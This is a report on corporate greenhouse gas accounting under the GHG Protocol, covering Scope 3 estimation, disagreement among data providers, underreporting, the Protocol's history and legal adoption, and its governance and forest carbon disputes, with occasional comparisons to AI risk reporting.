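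If the manufacturer improves its data by replacing its spend-based estimate with the mill's figure, its reported emissions halve. If the difference is significant, the company has to recalculate its base year, as it would after selling a plant. To do this, it needs the mill's emissions for the base year, and many suppliers probably kept no such records.

### Guessing what customers will do

Downstream estimates add guesses about the future. For a product that uses electricity, the calculation is:

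**lifetime emissions = number sold × uses over its lifetime × electricity per use × emission factor for electricity**

In a worked example from GHG Protocol, a company sells 11,500 washing machines. Each is expected to do 1,000 washes over its lifetime at 1.3 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per wash, and the electricity emits 0.5 kilograms of CO2e per kWh. The company would report all 7,475 tonnes in the year of sale. It knows how many machines it sold and can test how much electricity a wash takes, but it has to guess how many washes each machine will do and how clean the electricity will be.

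Counting emissions over a product's estimated lifetime can make manufacturers of durable products look worse. If the company makes a sturdier machine that lasts for 2,000 washes, its reported emissions double, even though its customers need half as many machines. GHG Protocol acknowledges this problem and recommends that these manufacturers also publish figures such as emissions per wash.

The estimate depends just as much on how customers use the product. In the same guidance, scenarios for an electric fan range from 20 days of use a year for five years to 60 days a year for eight years, always at six hours a day. Total use is therefore between 600 and 2,880 hours, so the highest estimate is almost five times the lowest. The stated purpose of comparing scenarios is to make sure that a company hasn't simply picked the one with the lowest emissions.

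The estimate also depends on how clean the electricity grid becomes, because a washing machine sold today may still be running in the late 2030s. If its electricity turns out to emit an average of 0.25 kilograms per kWh instead of 0.5, the estimate of 7,475 tonnes should have been about 3,740. Assuming cleaner grids would lower a manufacturer's figure immediately, even if the grids never improved. According to the agenda in GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Technical Working Group Meeting* (2026), the group revising the standard was still discussing in March 2026 which emission factors to allow for lifetime estimates, and was also considering annualised approaches.

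Companies that sell parts have to decide how much of the finished product's emissions to count as their own. In another of GHG Protocol's examples, a company sells ten 20-tonne engines for aircraft that weigh 500 tonnes. It counts 4% of the flight emissions because each engine makes up 4% of the aircraft's weight. Engines burn most of an aircraft's fuel, so allocating by fuel burned would give a far higher figure.

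A company that sells a material with many possible uses may not know how customers will use it. A steel beam, for example, might end up in a hospital or an oil rig. If the company can't reasonably estimate emissions after sale, the Protocol lets it leave out all four categories that cover them, but not just some of them, and it must disclose and justify the omission. Developers of general-purpose AI models often don't know how customers will use their models either, but a similar exemption for AI risk could leave out most of what readers of their risk reports want to know.

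Companies' figures would be easier to compare if they used the same assumptions. The GHG Protocol says that, ideally, each industry should agree on common assumptions about how customers use its products and have a third party verify them. If every manufacturer assumed 1,000 washes per machine, differences between their figures would no longer reflect different guesses about washing. The shared assumption could still be wrong, and it would hide real differences in how long the machines last.

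### The proposal for a ledger

Accounting professors Robert Kaplan and Karthik Ramanna argue that Scope 3 reporting requires figures that companies can't know. A company deals with its direct suppliers and customers, but Scope 3 also covers the suppliers' suppliers and whatever customers do with a product for years afterwards. In 2021 they proposed an alternative, E-ledgers, which treats emissions like costs and passes them along the supply chain with each sale. Carbon Measures, a coalition of businesses, now promotes this kind of accounting, according to WRI's *E-Ledgers vs. GHG Protocol Approaches to Emissions Reporting*.

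Under this system, each company calculates only its own direct emissions. It adds the emissions its suppliers transferred to it with their goods, divides the total among its products, and transfers each product's share to the buyer. In the steel example, the mill might receive 200 tonnes of emissions from the suppliers of its scrap and other materials and 200 from its electricity company, and emit 100 itself. It would then transfer 500 tonnes to the manufacturer with the steel.

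The manufacturer would add the 800 tonnes that came with its electricity and its own 55 tonnes of direct emissions, bringing the total to 1,355 tonnes. If it sold 80% of what it made, it would pass 1,084 tonnes to its customers and keep the other 271 on its ledger with the unsold stock.

The ledgers would have two advantages over averages and spend-based estimates. Each tonne belongs to one company at a time, so the ledgers of different companies could be meaningfully added up. A mill that cut its emissions would also pass on a lower number, and its customers would see the difference straight away.

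WRI, which helps run the Protocol and so has a stake in the argument, doubts that the ledger system would work in practice. A large company can have as many as 100,000 suppliers, and the ledger works only if nearly all of them take part. When one doesn't, somebody has to estimate its emissions, and that estimate becomes part of the figures for every later company in the chain. In a case study of a tyre company, the ledger covered only four of the 200 raw materials used in tyres, and even those figures relied on estimates. WRI sees little reason for companies to take part unless the law requires it.

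WRI's other main objection is that the ledger omits most downstream emissions. Burning the fuel that oil and gas companies sell typically accounts for about 90% of their total emissions, which the Protocol counts in their Scope 3. Under the ledger, an oil company would pass on the emissions from extracting and refining the oil, and whoever burned the fuel would be responsible for the emissions from burning it. If a private motorist burned it, it is unclear whether anyone would keep the ledger, and WRI asks what would happen to the motorist's liabilities when they die.

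Kaplan and Ramanna left downstream emissions out because including them counts tonnes twice, the data is hard to collect, and companies have more influence over their suppliers than over their customers. They later added a disclosure for some consumer products that use energy, reported per product rather than as a total. It doesn't cover products sold to other businesses, such as lorries and aircraft engines.

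A further proposal that builds on the ledger would let companies cancel their liabilities by paying for carbon removal. WRI objects that the proposal sets no limit on removals, so a company could in theory cancel all its liabilities without ever reducing its own emissions.

WRI defends Scope 3 by saying its purpose is to show companies where their largest sources of emissions are. It cites a CDP analysis of 16 high-impact sectors, which found that companies had significant emissions in only three of the 15 categories on average. Rough estimates are often good enough to find those three. If a car maker's vehicles emit 70 times as much as its factories, halving the estimate for the vehicles wouldn't change where the company should look first.

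But companies also use Scope 3 figures to claim year-to-year progress, and investors use them to compare companies. An estimate that could be off by half is a poor basis for either, and Kaplan and Ramanna's criticism seems right about those uses. WRI partly concedes this when it says that double counting matters if the goal is accounts in which each tonne appears only once.

For purchased goods, the two approaches are more similar than has been argued. The Protocol already gives priority to suppliers' own figures when they are good enough, and WBCSD, WRI's partner in running it, has a programme for companies to exchange product carbon footprints. Under either approach, a manufacturer could receive the same figure of 500 tonnes from the mill. The main disagreements are over whether the mill can then subtract those tonnes from its own account, and whether anyone reports emissions that occur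 after the final sale.

### What the draft revision would change

GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026), a progress update from March, describes draft proposals from a 65-member working group. The Protocol hasn't adopted any of them, and the public will be able to comment on a complete draft later. The most consequential change would come from the parallel revision of the Corporate Standard, which would require any company that claims to follow the Protocol to report its Scope 3 emissions.

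Companies that follow the separate Scope 3 standard must currently account for all Scope 3 emissions in the minimum boundary, but they can exclude any amount if they disclose and justify it. The draft would cap exclusions at 5% of required emissions, which 87% of the working group supported. Trivial emissions, such as those from making a company's paper clips, would count towards the cap. Materials whose final use the seller can't know would keep their exemption and wouldn't count towards it.

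To show that it is under the cap, a company would have to estimate all its required emissions every year, including those it wants to leave out. The draft recommends the best available data but would let the company use any method, so the choice of method can determine what it may exclude. Suppose the manufacturer has 20,000 tonnes of other required Scope 3 emissions and wants to exclude its steel. With the spend-based method, the steel's emissions come to 1,000 tonnes, or 4.8% of the total, and the manufacturer may leave them out. With the average-data method, they come to 1,900 tonnes, or 8.7%, and have to stay in.

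The working group also considered whether companies that have already estimated a source might as well report it, which would make the exclusion rule redundant. The case for keeping the rule is that it lets companies estimate small sources roughly and spend their effort on the large ones.

Under other proposals, companies would report required and optional emissions separately, so that a company doesn't look dirtier than its rivals just because it disclosed more. They would mark a category "not applicable" if they expect no emissions there and "excluded" if they have left it out under the 5% rule. A new sixteenth category, mostly optional, would cover activities that a company earns money from but never buys, sells or owns, such as deals it brokers.

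The draft would also require companies to split their Scope 3 emissions by the type of data behind them, which 80% of the working group supported. Under one of two options, the tiers would be:

- **Measured or specific:** the company measured the emissions physically, or calculated them from activity data and emission factors that are both specific to the source.
- **Other:** the data doesn't qualify as specific, as with most industry averages, but the calculation doesn't rely on spending.
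- **Spend-based:** the company multiplied money by an emission factor.
- **Unclassified:** the company is "unable or unwilling" to say.

The manufacturer's 500 tonnes could qualify as specific, its 1,900 would be "other" and its 1,000 would be spend-based. The second option sorts emissions in a similar way, by whether the data is primary or secondary and whether the calculation uses spending. The working group also discussed numerical quality scores for inventories, but its proposal uses tiers. GHG Protocol cautions that the type of data doesn't by itself show how accurate a figure is.

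Labels like these could be adapted to AI risk reporting more easily than most of the Protocol, because they don't require a common unit. A developer could label what it measured in a test separately from what it inferred about harm, even if nobody agreed on how to make the inference. The fourth tier, "unclassified", would be a weakness in AI reporting too. Under the first option, a company could put its entire Scope 3 total in that tier and still comply.

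## How far reported emissions can be compared

GHG Protocol's *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard* is intended to enable comparisons of one company's Scope 3 (value-chain) emissions over time and is "not designed to support comparisons between companies." Investors nevertheless often use reported emissions to rank companies.

Two companies' figures can differ because they used different methods, or because one company is larger or has a different structure. If a rival of the small manufacturer bought the same steel from the same mill, one could report 500 tonnes for it and the other 1,900, and both would be following the rules. A company that makes its own parts counts the factory's emissions in Scope 1, while a company that buys the parts counts those emissions in Scope 3.

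According to the standard, a valid comparison across companies would require them to use consistent methods and data and to publish additional information such as intensity ratios (emissions per unit of revenue or output). The standard suggests that reporting programmes and industry-specific guidance could provide more of this consistency. The Protocol therefore leaves others to do much of the work of making Scope 3 emissions comparable across companies.

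### How closely data providers agree

Large investors usually buy emissions data from commercial providers, which collect companies' published figures and estimate the missing ones. Researchers can test the data by comparing different providers' figures for the same companies.

*Corporate carbon emissions data for equity and bond portfolios* (Swinkels and Markwat, 2023) compared emissions data from four providers (Trucost, ISS, MSCI and CDP) for the companies in four large share and bond indices. For shares in developed markets, the providers' totals for Scopes 1 and 2, relative to the companies' value, were within 6% of each other. With Scope 3 included, CDP's total was about 30% higher than MSCI's. The gaps were larger for high-yield bonds, whose issuers are riskier borrowers and often publish no emissions figures. For these bonds, the largest gap with Scope 3 included was between 35% and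 64%, depending on the measure and on how the researchers filled in data for missing companies.

The investment consultancy Meketa ran a similar test with seven providers, described in *Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Bernstein, Panthi and colleagues, 2024). It asked each provider for the 2021 emissions of companies in the S&P 500 and in the MSCI ACWI, an index of almost 3,000 large and medium-sized companies worldwide. It then calculated the correlations between the providers' figures and counted how many of the 15 largest emitters the providers had in common. A correlation of 100% means that two providers' figures rise and fall exactly together, even if one provider's are consistently higher.

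| Index | Scopes | Correlations between providers | Top 15 emitters in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1 and 2 | 100% | 12 |
| S&P 500 | 3 | 73–99% | 10 |
| MSCI ACWI | 1 and 2 | 77–99% | 9 |
| MSCI ACWI | 3 | 42–89% | 3 |

Bernstein and colleagues warn that one extreme value can sharply lower a correlation, so the lowest correlations may exaggerate the disagreement between providers. But providers also disagree about which companies emit the most. An investor who wanted to avoid the world's 15 largest Scope 3 emitters would get very different lists from different providers.

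The providers agree closely on Scopes 1 and 2 because they mostly copy the same published figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence that companies' emissions can be compared than it may seem. In Swinkels and Markwat's data, companies making up 85 to 88% of the developed-market share index had reported their own emissions. Those reported figures can still differ in method. BP and Shell, for example, use different organisational boundaries.

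Agreement between providers is a better test when they have to estimate emissions. Swinkels and Markwat cite earlier studies that found correlations between providers of around 0.97 for reported Scope 1 emissions and 0.85 for estimated ones. They also cite a study of ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters, that found correlations between agencies of 0.38 to 0.71. Rating agencies have no common unit and no agreed list of what to count. Emissions providers have both, which probably explains much of why their estimates agree better, although emissions are also easier to estimate than something like good governance.

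### When providers replace companies' own figures

Data providers can disagree even about figures that companies have published. In *Scope 3 Emissions*, a working paper later published in PLOS Climate, Nguyen, Diaz-Rainey and colleagues (2022) matched Scope 3 totals from Bloomberg, Refinitiv and ISS for 2013 to 2019, giving 6,725 observations, each covering one company in one year. They counted two figures as identical if the difference was at most 1%.

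Bloomberg and Refinitiv both collect the emissions figures that companies report, yet only 68% of their figures were identical, and 16% differed by more than a fifth. Some of these differences come from the companies, which may publish different figures in different places or revise them later. Clarity AI, which also sells emissions data, compared the figures 859 companies gave CDP with those in their annual or sustainability reports. One in five companies gave different figures, even though the comparison covered only Scopes 1 and 2.

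Almost none of the ISS figures matched those of the other two providers, and only 5% came within 20% of them. Nguyen and colleagues explain in the published version that ISS replaces companies' reported Scope 3 emissions with its own model estimates. This also changes the rankings. When the researchers sorted the observations into ten equal groups by emissions, Bloomberg and Refinitiv put 82% of them in the same group, while Bloomberg and ISS agreed on only 22%, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

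There is a reasonable case for replacing the reported figures with estimates, because applying one model to every company removes differences in method. Swinkels and Markwat note that MSCI also uses only estimates for Scope 3, because it considers companies' own reporting too poor. Academics have produced comparable estimates too, for instance in *Scope 3 Emissions of 2,000 Companies and 19,000 Subsegments*, which covers about 2,000 global companies.

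A model based on industry averages, like a spend-based estimate, misses how a company differs from the average. Bernstein and colleagues found that every provider's estimated Scope 3 emissions correlated more strongly with revenue than reported emissions did. An investor who used these estimates to pick low emitters might partly be picking companies with low sales.

More sophisticated models help only a little. Nguyen and colleagues tried several kinds of machine learning to predict Scope 3 emissions from companies' financial data, and even their best estimates of the total were off by a factor of nearly four on average. In *Scope for Divergence*, a review for the research institute EDHEC-Risk Climate, Ducoulombier (2024) prefers modelled figures to reported ones in their current state, but considers the modelled ones not specific enough for fine comparisons across companies.

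### What companies leave out

A company can make its Scope 3 total much smaller by omitting a category. If Volkswagen left out emissions from the use of its products, its 2025 total would fall from 883.7 million tonnes to about 131 million.

Omissions on this scale have been common. In Nguyen and colleagues' data for 2010 to 2019, companies that broke down their Scope 3 emissions reported an average of only 3.75 of the 15 categories. Of these reports, 84% included business travel, which made up less than 1% of the emissions, while only 18% included the use of sold products, which made up almost two thirds. Companies seem to report what is easy to calculate. They can get a list of flights from a travel agent, but a carmaker can't get a list of every journey its cars will make. AI developers could likewise report in most detail on the risks that are easiest to test.

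When Nguyen and colleagues filled the gaps with typical values from similar companies, total Scope 3 emissions rose by about 60%. A study from the Technical University of Munich found an even larger gap. Klaaßen and Stoll (2021), in *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints*, examined 56 technology companies and corrected their figures for three kinds of error:

- **Reporting inconsistency:** the company gave a lower Scope 3 figure in its own report than it gave to CDP.
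- **Boundary incompleteness:** the company reported a category but didn't cover everything in its minimum boundary, for example by leaving out suppliers further up the chain.
- **Activity exclusion:** the company left out a relevant category altogether.

The corrections added 391 million tonnes of CO2e a year, split almost evenly between upstream and downstream emissions. The companies' own reports had omitted about half of their total emissions. The corrected total is an estimate and covers only one industry, so companies in general may not omit half.

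For comparing companies, the variation in how much they leave out matters more than the average. If every company left out half of its emissions, the rankings would still be right. But Klaaßen and Stoll's corrections raised one company's total by 0.06% and multiplied another's by 185, and the median increase was a factor of four. A ranking based on the published figures would partly reward companies for leaving out emissions.

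Reporting has become more complete. The average number of categories reported in Nguyen and colleagues' data rose from 1.72 in 2010 to 4.69 in 2019. More companies also report Scope 3 at all. Bloomberg Law's *More Global Companies Report Pollution From Suppliers, Customers* (2026) cites a survey by the consulting firm Sphera in which 73% reported it voluntarily, up from 49% two years earlier. However, 45% of the 1,034 sustainability managers surveyed had limited confidence in the data's accuracy. More complete reporting also disrupts comparisons over time, because a company that adds a category appears to have increased its emissions unless it recalculates the earlier years.

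### Comparing one company over time

The Scope 3 Standard is meant for comparing emissions over time, but even this is difficult in practice. Trellis' *Volatile company carbon footprints skew Scope 3 estimates, study finds* (2025) describes a study by the University of St Gallen and ctrl+s, a climate technology company in Berlin. The researchers tracked the emissions that 62 European companies disclosed to CDP over five years from 2018. All 62 had committed to targets with the Science Based Targets initiative, so they were probably more careful than most.

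The figures for all 62 companies swung strongly. Philips' total nearly doubled in one year and was below its 2018 level the year after. The researchers haven't yet established the causes, but Moritz Nill, the head of ctrl+s, is sure that specific measures to cut emissions didn't cause the swings. He says such measures would be more likely to change a total by about 2% a year. Footprints can also change when a company buys or sells a business, drops a product line or changes its accounting method.

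These swings also affect other companies' accounts. Some companies estimate the emissions from their purchases by taking a share of a supplier's total. If the supplier takes over a dirtier business, its customers' reported Scope 3 emissions may rise even though they buy the same products as before.

Companies also revise figures they have already published. Suppose a company reports 100 tonnes for one year and 105 for the next, but the second report also corrects the first year's figure to 110. Emissions rose 5% according to the original figures but fell almost 5% according to the second report.

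Cohen and Rouen (2025) examined 900 emissions disclosures from 276 of the largest US companies and concluded that they were unreliable. Harvard Kennedy School reports that 74% of S&P 500 companies revised their emissions data at least once between 2010 and 2020, usually upwards. Cohen and Rouen estimated that more than 135 million tonnes of emissions had gone unreported. E&E News' *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions* describes a broader analysis of reports from 724 companies up to 2024, which also found that companies usually revise upwards.

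Good accounting sometimes requires a revision, because the Protocol requires companies to recalculate their base year after large changes, as Endesa did when it sold its power plants. But companies both buy and sell businesses, so we would expect these recalculations to go in both directions. Revisions tend to be upward, which suggests that the first figures were often too low. In OneStop ESG's *Harvard Study Finds 74% of S&P 500 Companies Revised Their Emissions*, Rouen says that companies often revise their emissions silently, whereas a correction to financial accounts brings regulatory scrutiny and detailed disclosure.

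Some of the underreporting may be deliberate. In *Do Firms Manipulate Their Carbon Emissions Reporting?*, Gipper, Sampson and Shi (2026) compared reported emissions with a model's estimates for companies involved in 480 public controversies over their effects on the climate. They found that companies underreported in the four years after a controversy. The result depends on how good the model is, but they also found more underreporting among companies that avoided costly emissions cuts, as one would expect if it were intentional.

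Companies that report their emissions carefully can look worse than their peers. Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon (2024), in *On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting*, found that companies that had an outside party check their figures reported a carbon intensity 9.5% higher on average than their peers did. The same companies later cut their intensity by 3.3%. An investor who compared reported figures without considering whether they had been checked would tend to penalise companies that were more serious about reducing emissions.

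Some of the change in reported emissions is real. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Emission Impossible* (2026) reports that median Scope 1 emissions among companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, fell by 41% between 2021 and 2025. The telecoms company AT&T reported a 48% cut, much of which is probably real because it is closely tied to a smaller vehicle fleet. But the article attributes the large cuts at individual companies to changes in data and calculation methods as well as in operations. The median may also have fallen because smaller companies started reporting.

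### What the common method achieved for each scope

The common method has worked best for Scope 1. Most large companies publish a Scope 1 figure, usually based on their own fuel records, and someone who knows which organisational boundary each company used can roughly compare the figures. Differences of a few per cent mean little, because boundary choices, errors and missing checks can each affect a figure by at least that much.

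Companies' Scope 2 emissions can be compared only if they are calculated by the same method, and data providers don't always ensure this. Swinkels and Markwat found that about 40% of companies reported both a location-based and a market-based figure, while the rest reported only a location-based one. ISS used the market-based figure when there was one and the location-based figure otherwise, without marking which it had used. A company with wind certificates could therefore appear to have lower emissions than a rival on the same grid that had also bought certificates but reported only its location-based figure.

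Scope 1 and 2 data are good enough for research on total emissions if used with care. Weaver, Abrams and colleagues (2026) conclude in *An audit of corporate decarbonisation ambition against low carbon futures* that company reporting can now supplement global emissions forecasts, although an error by one large emitter could still distort the totals. They left out Scope 3 data, which they found sparse and highly anomalous. Companies' Scope 3 disclosures for 2021–22 added up to about 211% of global emissions. Double counting and the up-front counting of products' lifetime emissions make that sum useless as an estimate of what reached the atmosphere.

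Scope 3 figures still have uses that don't require comparing individual companies. The EDHEC Climate Institute suggests that investors use them to guide overall policy, decide how much to invest in each sector, or start a conversation with a company. A company can also use its own figures to find its largest sources of emissions. GHG Protocol reports that when the energy company National Grid compiled a full Scope 3 inventory, the use of sold products was by far the largest source.

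Rough estimates are usually enough to show a company where most of its emissions come from, but it needs one for every category that might be large. A precise figure for business travel, for example, won't show this if the company leaves out emissions from the use of its products.

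## How a private method came to be written into disclosure law

Governments wrote the Greenhouse Gas Protocol into disclosure rules largely because companies were already using it. When its first edition appeared in 2001, no government had a comparable method for measuring a whole company's emissions. The Protocol spread through voluntary programmes for two decades. Its use in law has made every technical choice in it more consequential, and the two organisations that run it have had trouble adjusting.

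### From BP's inventory to the first edition

By 1997 many people were measuring greenhouse gases, but almost all of them measured the emissions of countries or the effects of individual offset projects. In *Private Standards in the Climate Regime*, Green (2010) found evidence of only one comparable effort to measure a whole company's emissions, at BP. BP planned to use an internal trading scheme to cut its emissions to 10% below their 1990 level by 2010, and it had to measure them before it could trade them. Within months it wrote its own reporting protocol for carbon dioxide, and by the end of 1997 it had inventories for 1990 and for 1994 to 1996.

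In October 1998, BP, General Motors, the agriculture company Monsanto and the World Resources Institute (WRI) publicly called on businesses to measure and report their emissions, and promised to develop a joint method. WRI then discovered that the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD) had a similar plan. According to WRI's own history, the two organizations' partnership began over a beer in a pub, where Janet Ranganathan of WRI met David Moorcroft of WBCSD.

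Ranganathan recalls that one of the harder questions was whether a company should report only on its own operations or on its whole value chain. The three scopes were the compromise, and reporting on the value chain stayed voluntary.

Companies road-tested the first draft, and accounting firms checked whether its results could be replicated. The first edition, published in September 2001, listed more than 300 contributors from about 200 organisations. A revised edition, published in 2004 after two years of work based on companies' experience with the first, is still current.

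### Why a private body could fill the gap

Green explains the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's success by what companies wanted and why no public body supplied it. Many companies expected climate regulation eventually, especially after governments signed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions targets for rich countries. Companies that measured their emissions early could establish a baseline, have a say in the rules and perhaps get credit for early cuts. Moorcroft told Green that if businesses leave everything to regulators, "you're stuck with whatever comes out."

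A ready-made method also saved each company from having to invent one. When the cement maker Holcim surveyed its own holdings in 1999, it found them using seven methods that gave widely different results for the same activities. And some companies wanted to look responsible, which was easier with a method that environmental groups had helped write.

Governments were too divided over emissions trading to meet this demand themselves. The United States and its allies wanted to let countries meet their targets by buying emission cuts made elsewhere, while the European Union wanted the cuts made at home. Accounting for companies' emissions looked like a first step towards trading, so this dispute kept it off the agenda. The obvious international body, the secretariat of the UN climate convention, had no mandate to work on such accounting and only 58 professional staff in 2001. The Protocol had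 a project team of 22 for this one task.

Green adds that private bodies can only take on such a role if they have the expertise. In this case the knowledge was thin and scattered across a few companies and agencies, and WRI and WBCSD were the first to gather it. AI developers know a lot about testing their models but much less about estimating the harm that would follow, and collecting what they know into one method wouldn't fill that gap.

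Much of Green's evidence comes from interviews with people who built or promoted the Protocol, and they may remember the process as more harmonious than it was. Her argument about government deadlock is better supported, since the Kyoto negotiations are well documented.

### Heading off rival standards

A measurement convention is much less useful if it has a competitor. WRI and WBCSD worked together partly for this reason, and including WBCSD's members made it less likely that industry would write a rival standard. The drafters took part as individuals instead of negotiating for their employers. They also made parts of the method optional, so a company that disliked one of those parts could ignore it without opposing the whole standard.

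The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) became a major funder of the Protocol in 2001 and adopted its method for Climate Leaders, the agency's voluntary reporting programme. Companies could see from this that a likely future regulator took the Protocol seriously. One EPA official told Green that working with WRI also "gave them cover" to pursue a policy at odds with the Bush administration's views.

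The UN Environment Programme had published a simpler method in 2000 but did little to promote it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was a more serious competitor. It wanted its own method even after companies had started using the Protocol. Some participants blamed the oil and gas industry for this, and another blamed ISO's way of thinking. After about five years of negotiation, ISO adopted ISO 14064-1, which Green calls almost identical to the Protocol. The main difference was that ISO required outside verification.

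By 2010, about 25 major reporting programmes and more than half of the companies reporting to CDP used the Protocol. But nearly all of the programmes were voluntary. Of the seven emissions trading schemes then operating, only the Chicago Climate Exchange used it. The others mostly counted emissions at each plant, which avoids double counting. The Protocol was better suited to disclosure, and lawmakers later adopted it for that purpose.

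### How a law refers to an outside method

A disclosure rule can require companies to follow an outside method, or only to consider it, which lets them depart from it. It can also copy parts of the method into its own text, where the method's owner can no longer change them. Or it can require a figure without specifying the method.

If a law names a method, its drafters also have to decide what happens when the method changes. They can fix an edition, so that revisions apply only once lawmakers adopt them, or have each new edition apply automatically. The small manufacturer from the earlier examples could report 55 tonnes today if it bought enough solar certificates, but 455 if the Protocol made it match them to its electricity use hour by hour. If new editions applied automatically, a private board's vote for that rule would add 400 tonnes to the figure the manufacturer must legally report.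 The figure would stay the same if the law fixed the current edition, even if everybody agreed that the new rule was better.

In 2023, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), part of the foundation behind the accounting rules used in most countries outside the United States, issued IFRS S2, a climate disclosure standard that becomes binding where governments adopt it. IFRS S2 requires companies to measure emissions in accordance with the 2004 edition of the Corporate Standard, unless a regulator or stock exchange requires a different method. It also has some rules of its own. It requires the location-based Scope 2 figure and information about electricity contracts, but not a second, market-based total.

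The EU's standard on climate change, ESRS E1, is looser. The GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) describes it as requiring companies to "consider" the Protocol's requirements and principles. The version of ESRS E1 adopted in 2023 also names particular editions of the Protocol's standards and sets its own rules on which subsidiaries and joint ventures to include.

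California's SB 253, a 2023 law, requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to report their emissions in conformity with the Protocol. The law doesn't name an edition, which makes it less clear what happens when the Protocol changes. From 2033, the state's regulator may adopt a different standard if it finds a better one.

| Rule | Use of the Protocol | Edition | Status in late 2026 |
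|---|---|---|---|
| IFRS S2 | Required, unless a regulator or exchange requires another method | Fixed (2004) | More than 40 jurisdictions have adopted it or have plans to |
| ESRS E1 | Companies must consider it | Fixed in the 2023 text | Large companies report under it, but the EU has narrowed the law to those with over 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover |
| SB 253 | Required | None named | First Scope 1 and 2 reports were due in August 2026, and Scope 3 reporting is due to start in 2027 |

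All three copy the definitions of the scopes into their own text. They also require Scope 3 figures, which the Corporate Standard had left voluntary and which are the least comparable across companies. IFRS S2 and ESRS E1 require these figures only where the information is material, meaning important enough to affect readers' decisions.

### The American rule that never took effect

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024. Its 2022 proposal would have required many companies to report Scope 3 emissions. The final rule dropped that requirement and called for only larger companies to report Scopes 1 and 2, and only where the figures were material. It defined those scopes much as the Protocol does but would have let companies choose their method as long as they described it.

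States and business groups sued, and the SEC suspended the rule within a month. In March 2025, under new leadership, the SEC stopped defending the rule in court. That September the court put the case on hold until the SEC either defended the rule again or reconsidered it, and no company has had to report under the rule.

The SEC's retreat changed which companies must report their emissions, but it didn't damage the method, which doesn't depend on any one government. Many large American companies will still have to report because they do business in California or Europe. An AI measurement convention that existed only in one country's law would be more vulnerable to a reversal like the SEC's.

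### Whether mandatory reporting reduced emissions

Downar and colleagues (2021) linked the United Kingdom's reporting requirement for listed companies, which took effect in 2013, to a cut in emissions of about 8%. Their study is the best-known evidence that a disclosure rule can change companies' behaviour.

The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the changes in two groups over the same period. For instance, if the British companies' emissions had fallen by 12% and the other European companies' by 4%, the estimated effect would be 8 percentage points. The comparison assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new rule.

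The emissions data came from the EU's emissions trading system, which already required large plants to report verified figures. This is the study's main strength, because it let the researchers compare both groups' emissions before and after 2013 without relying on figures that existed only because of the new rule. They also found no significant change in the British companies' gross margins, so the cuts don't seem to have been very costly.

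The trading system covers direct emissions from large European plants, so the result doesn't extend to Scope 3 emissions or to factories elsewhere. Other British policies were also changing, including a tax on fossil fuels burned in power stations that began in April 2013. Any difference between the two groups could reflect such policies if the analysis didn't fully separate their effects from those of the reporting rule.

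The British rule also let companies choose their method, as long as they said which one they used. The 8% effect therefore supports requiring companies to publish much more strongly than it supports requiring them all to use the same method. A similar effect on AI companies would be hard to detect, because researchers have no independent record of AI risk like the one the trading system gave them for emissions.

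### A new governance structure

For most of its history, the Protocol was an informal collaboration between its two hosts and hundreds of outside experts. It set up formal governing bodies in 2024, a change it linked to growing demands from regulators, other standard-setters and companies.

Technical working groups of outside experts now draft proposals with the help of a secretariat employed by WRI and WBCSD. An Independent Standards Board decides on the content and needs a two-thirds majority to approve a standard. A Steering Committee then ratifies the standard, but checks only whether the Board followed procedure. When proposals conflict, the Board is supposed to put scientific integrity first, ahead of both support for climate action and ease of use.

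Danny Cullenward, an economist and lawyer, criticised this structure in *Governing the Greenhouse Gas Protocol*, which the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy published in April 2026. He disclosed that he was a member of the Board at the time and that he and a colleague had filed a formal complaint about its work.

Cullenward counted five people from business or finance among the Board's 11 members, four researchers and nobody from an environmental group. Eight of the Steering Committee's 11 members came from business or finance and none from research. Two came from environmental groups, one of them WRI itself. Some of his labels are debatable (he counts the manager of Canada's public pension fund as finance), but reclassifying one or two people wouldn't change the overall balance much. He worries that scientists on a Board without environmental groups end up arguing directly with business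 members, and so look like one more interest group.

He also complained about secrecy. The Board voted by secret ballot, its members had signed non-disclosure agreements, and it had published no minutes since it began meeting in September 2024, although its own rules required them. The Protocol has since started to publish minutes. Those of the January 2026 meeting, in GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), were approved on 22 July, more than six months later. The Protocol publishes only vote totals, so readers still can't tell whether the scientists and the business members voted differently.

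### The forest carbon dispute

Cullenward's complaint was about how companies should account for cutting down trees. The working group on forests produced two rival methods in spring 2025, one from its independent scientists and one from forest industry and landowner organisations.

The scientists' method, activity-based accounting, compares cutting trees with leaving them standing. The industry's method builds on the managed land proxy, an approach used in national inventories, and counts the overall change in carbon stored in the forest that supplies the wood. For example, a forest might absorb 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if left unlogged. If loggers remove wood holding the equivalent of 300 tonnes, the forest still gains 700. Under the industry's method, the wood's buyers would share a removal of 700 tonnes. Under the scientists' method, they would report roughly 300 tonnes of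 emissions, less whatever stayed stored in furniture and buildings.

If the buyers divided the 700 tonnes by how much wood each had bought, a company could improve its figure by buying more. The scientists make this objection in GHG Protocol's *FCA Activity Based Accounting Response* (2026). They argue that in a national inventory, more logging leaves less forest growth and makes the country's figure worse, but in a company's Scope 3 the effect is reversed and most harvesting counts as a removal. SourceMaterial's *Lobbyists push for declaration that felling trees helps the climate* (2026) reports that in a pilot test, one US paper company's use of wood counted as a removal of 45 million tonnes, more than Sweden emits in a year.

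The industry side cites support from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but the scientists reply that the panel has never endorsed the proxy for companies or products. A better argument for the industry's method is that surveyors can measure how much a forest has grown, while nobody can observe how much it would have grown without logging. That is a real advantage, but the method is still a poor measure of a company's emissions because the figure improves when the company uses more wood, regardless of how the logging affected the forest.

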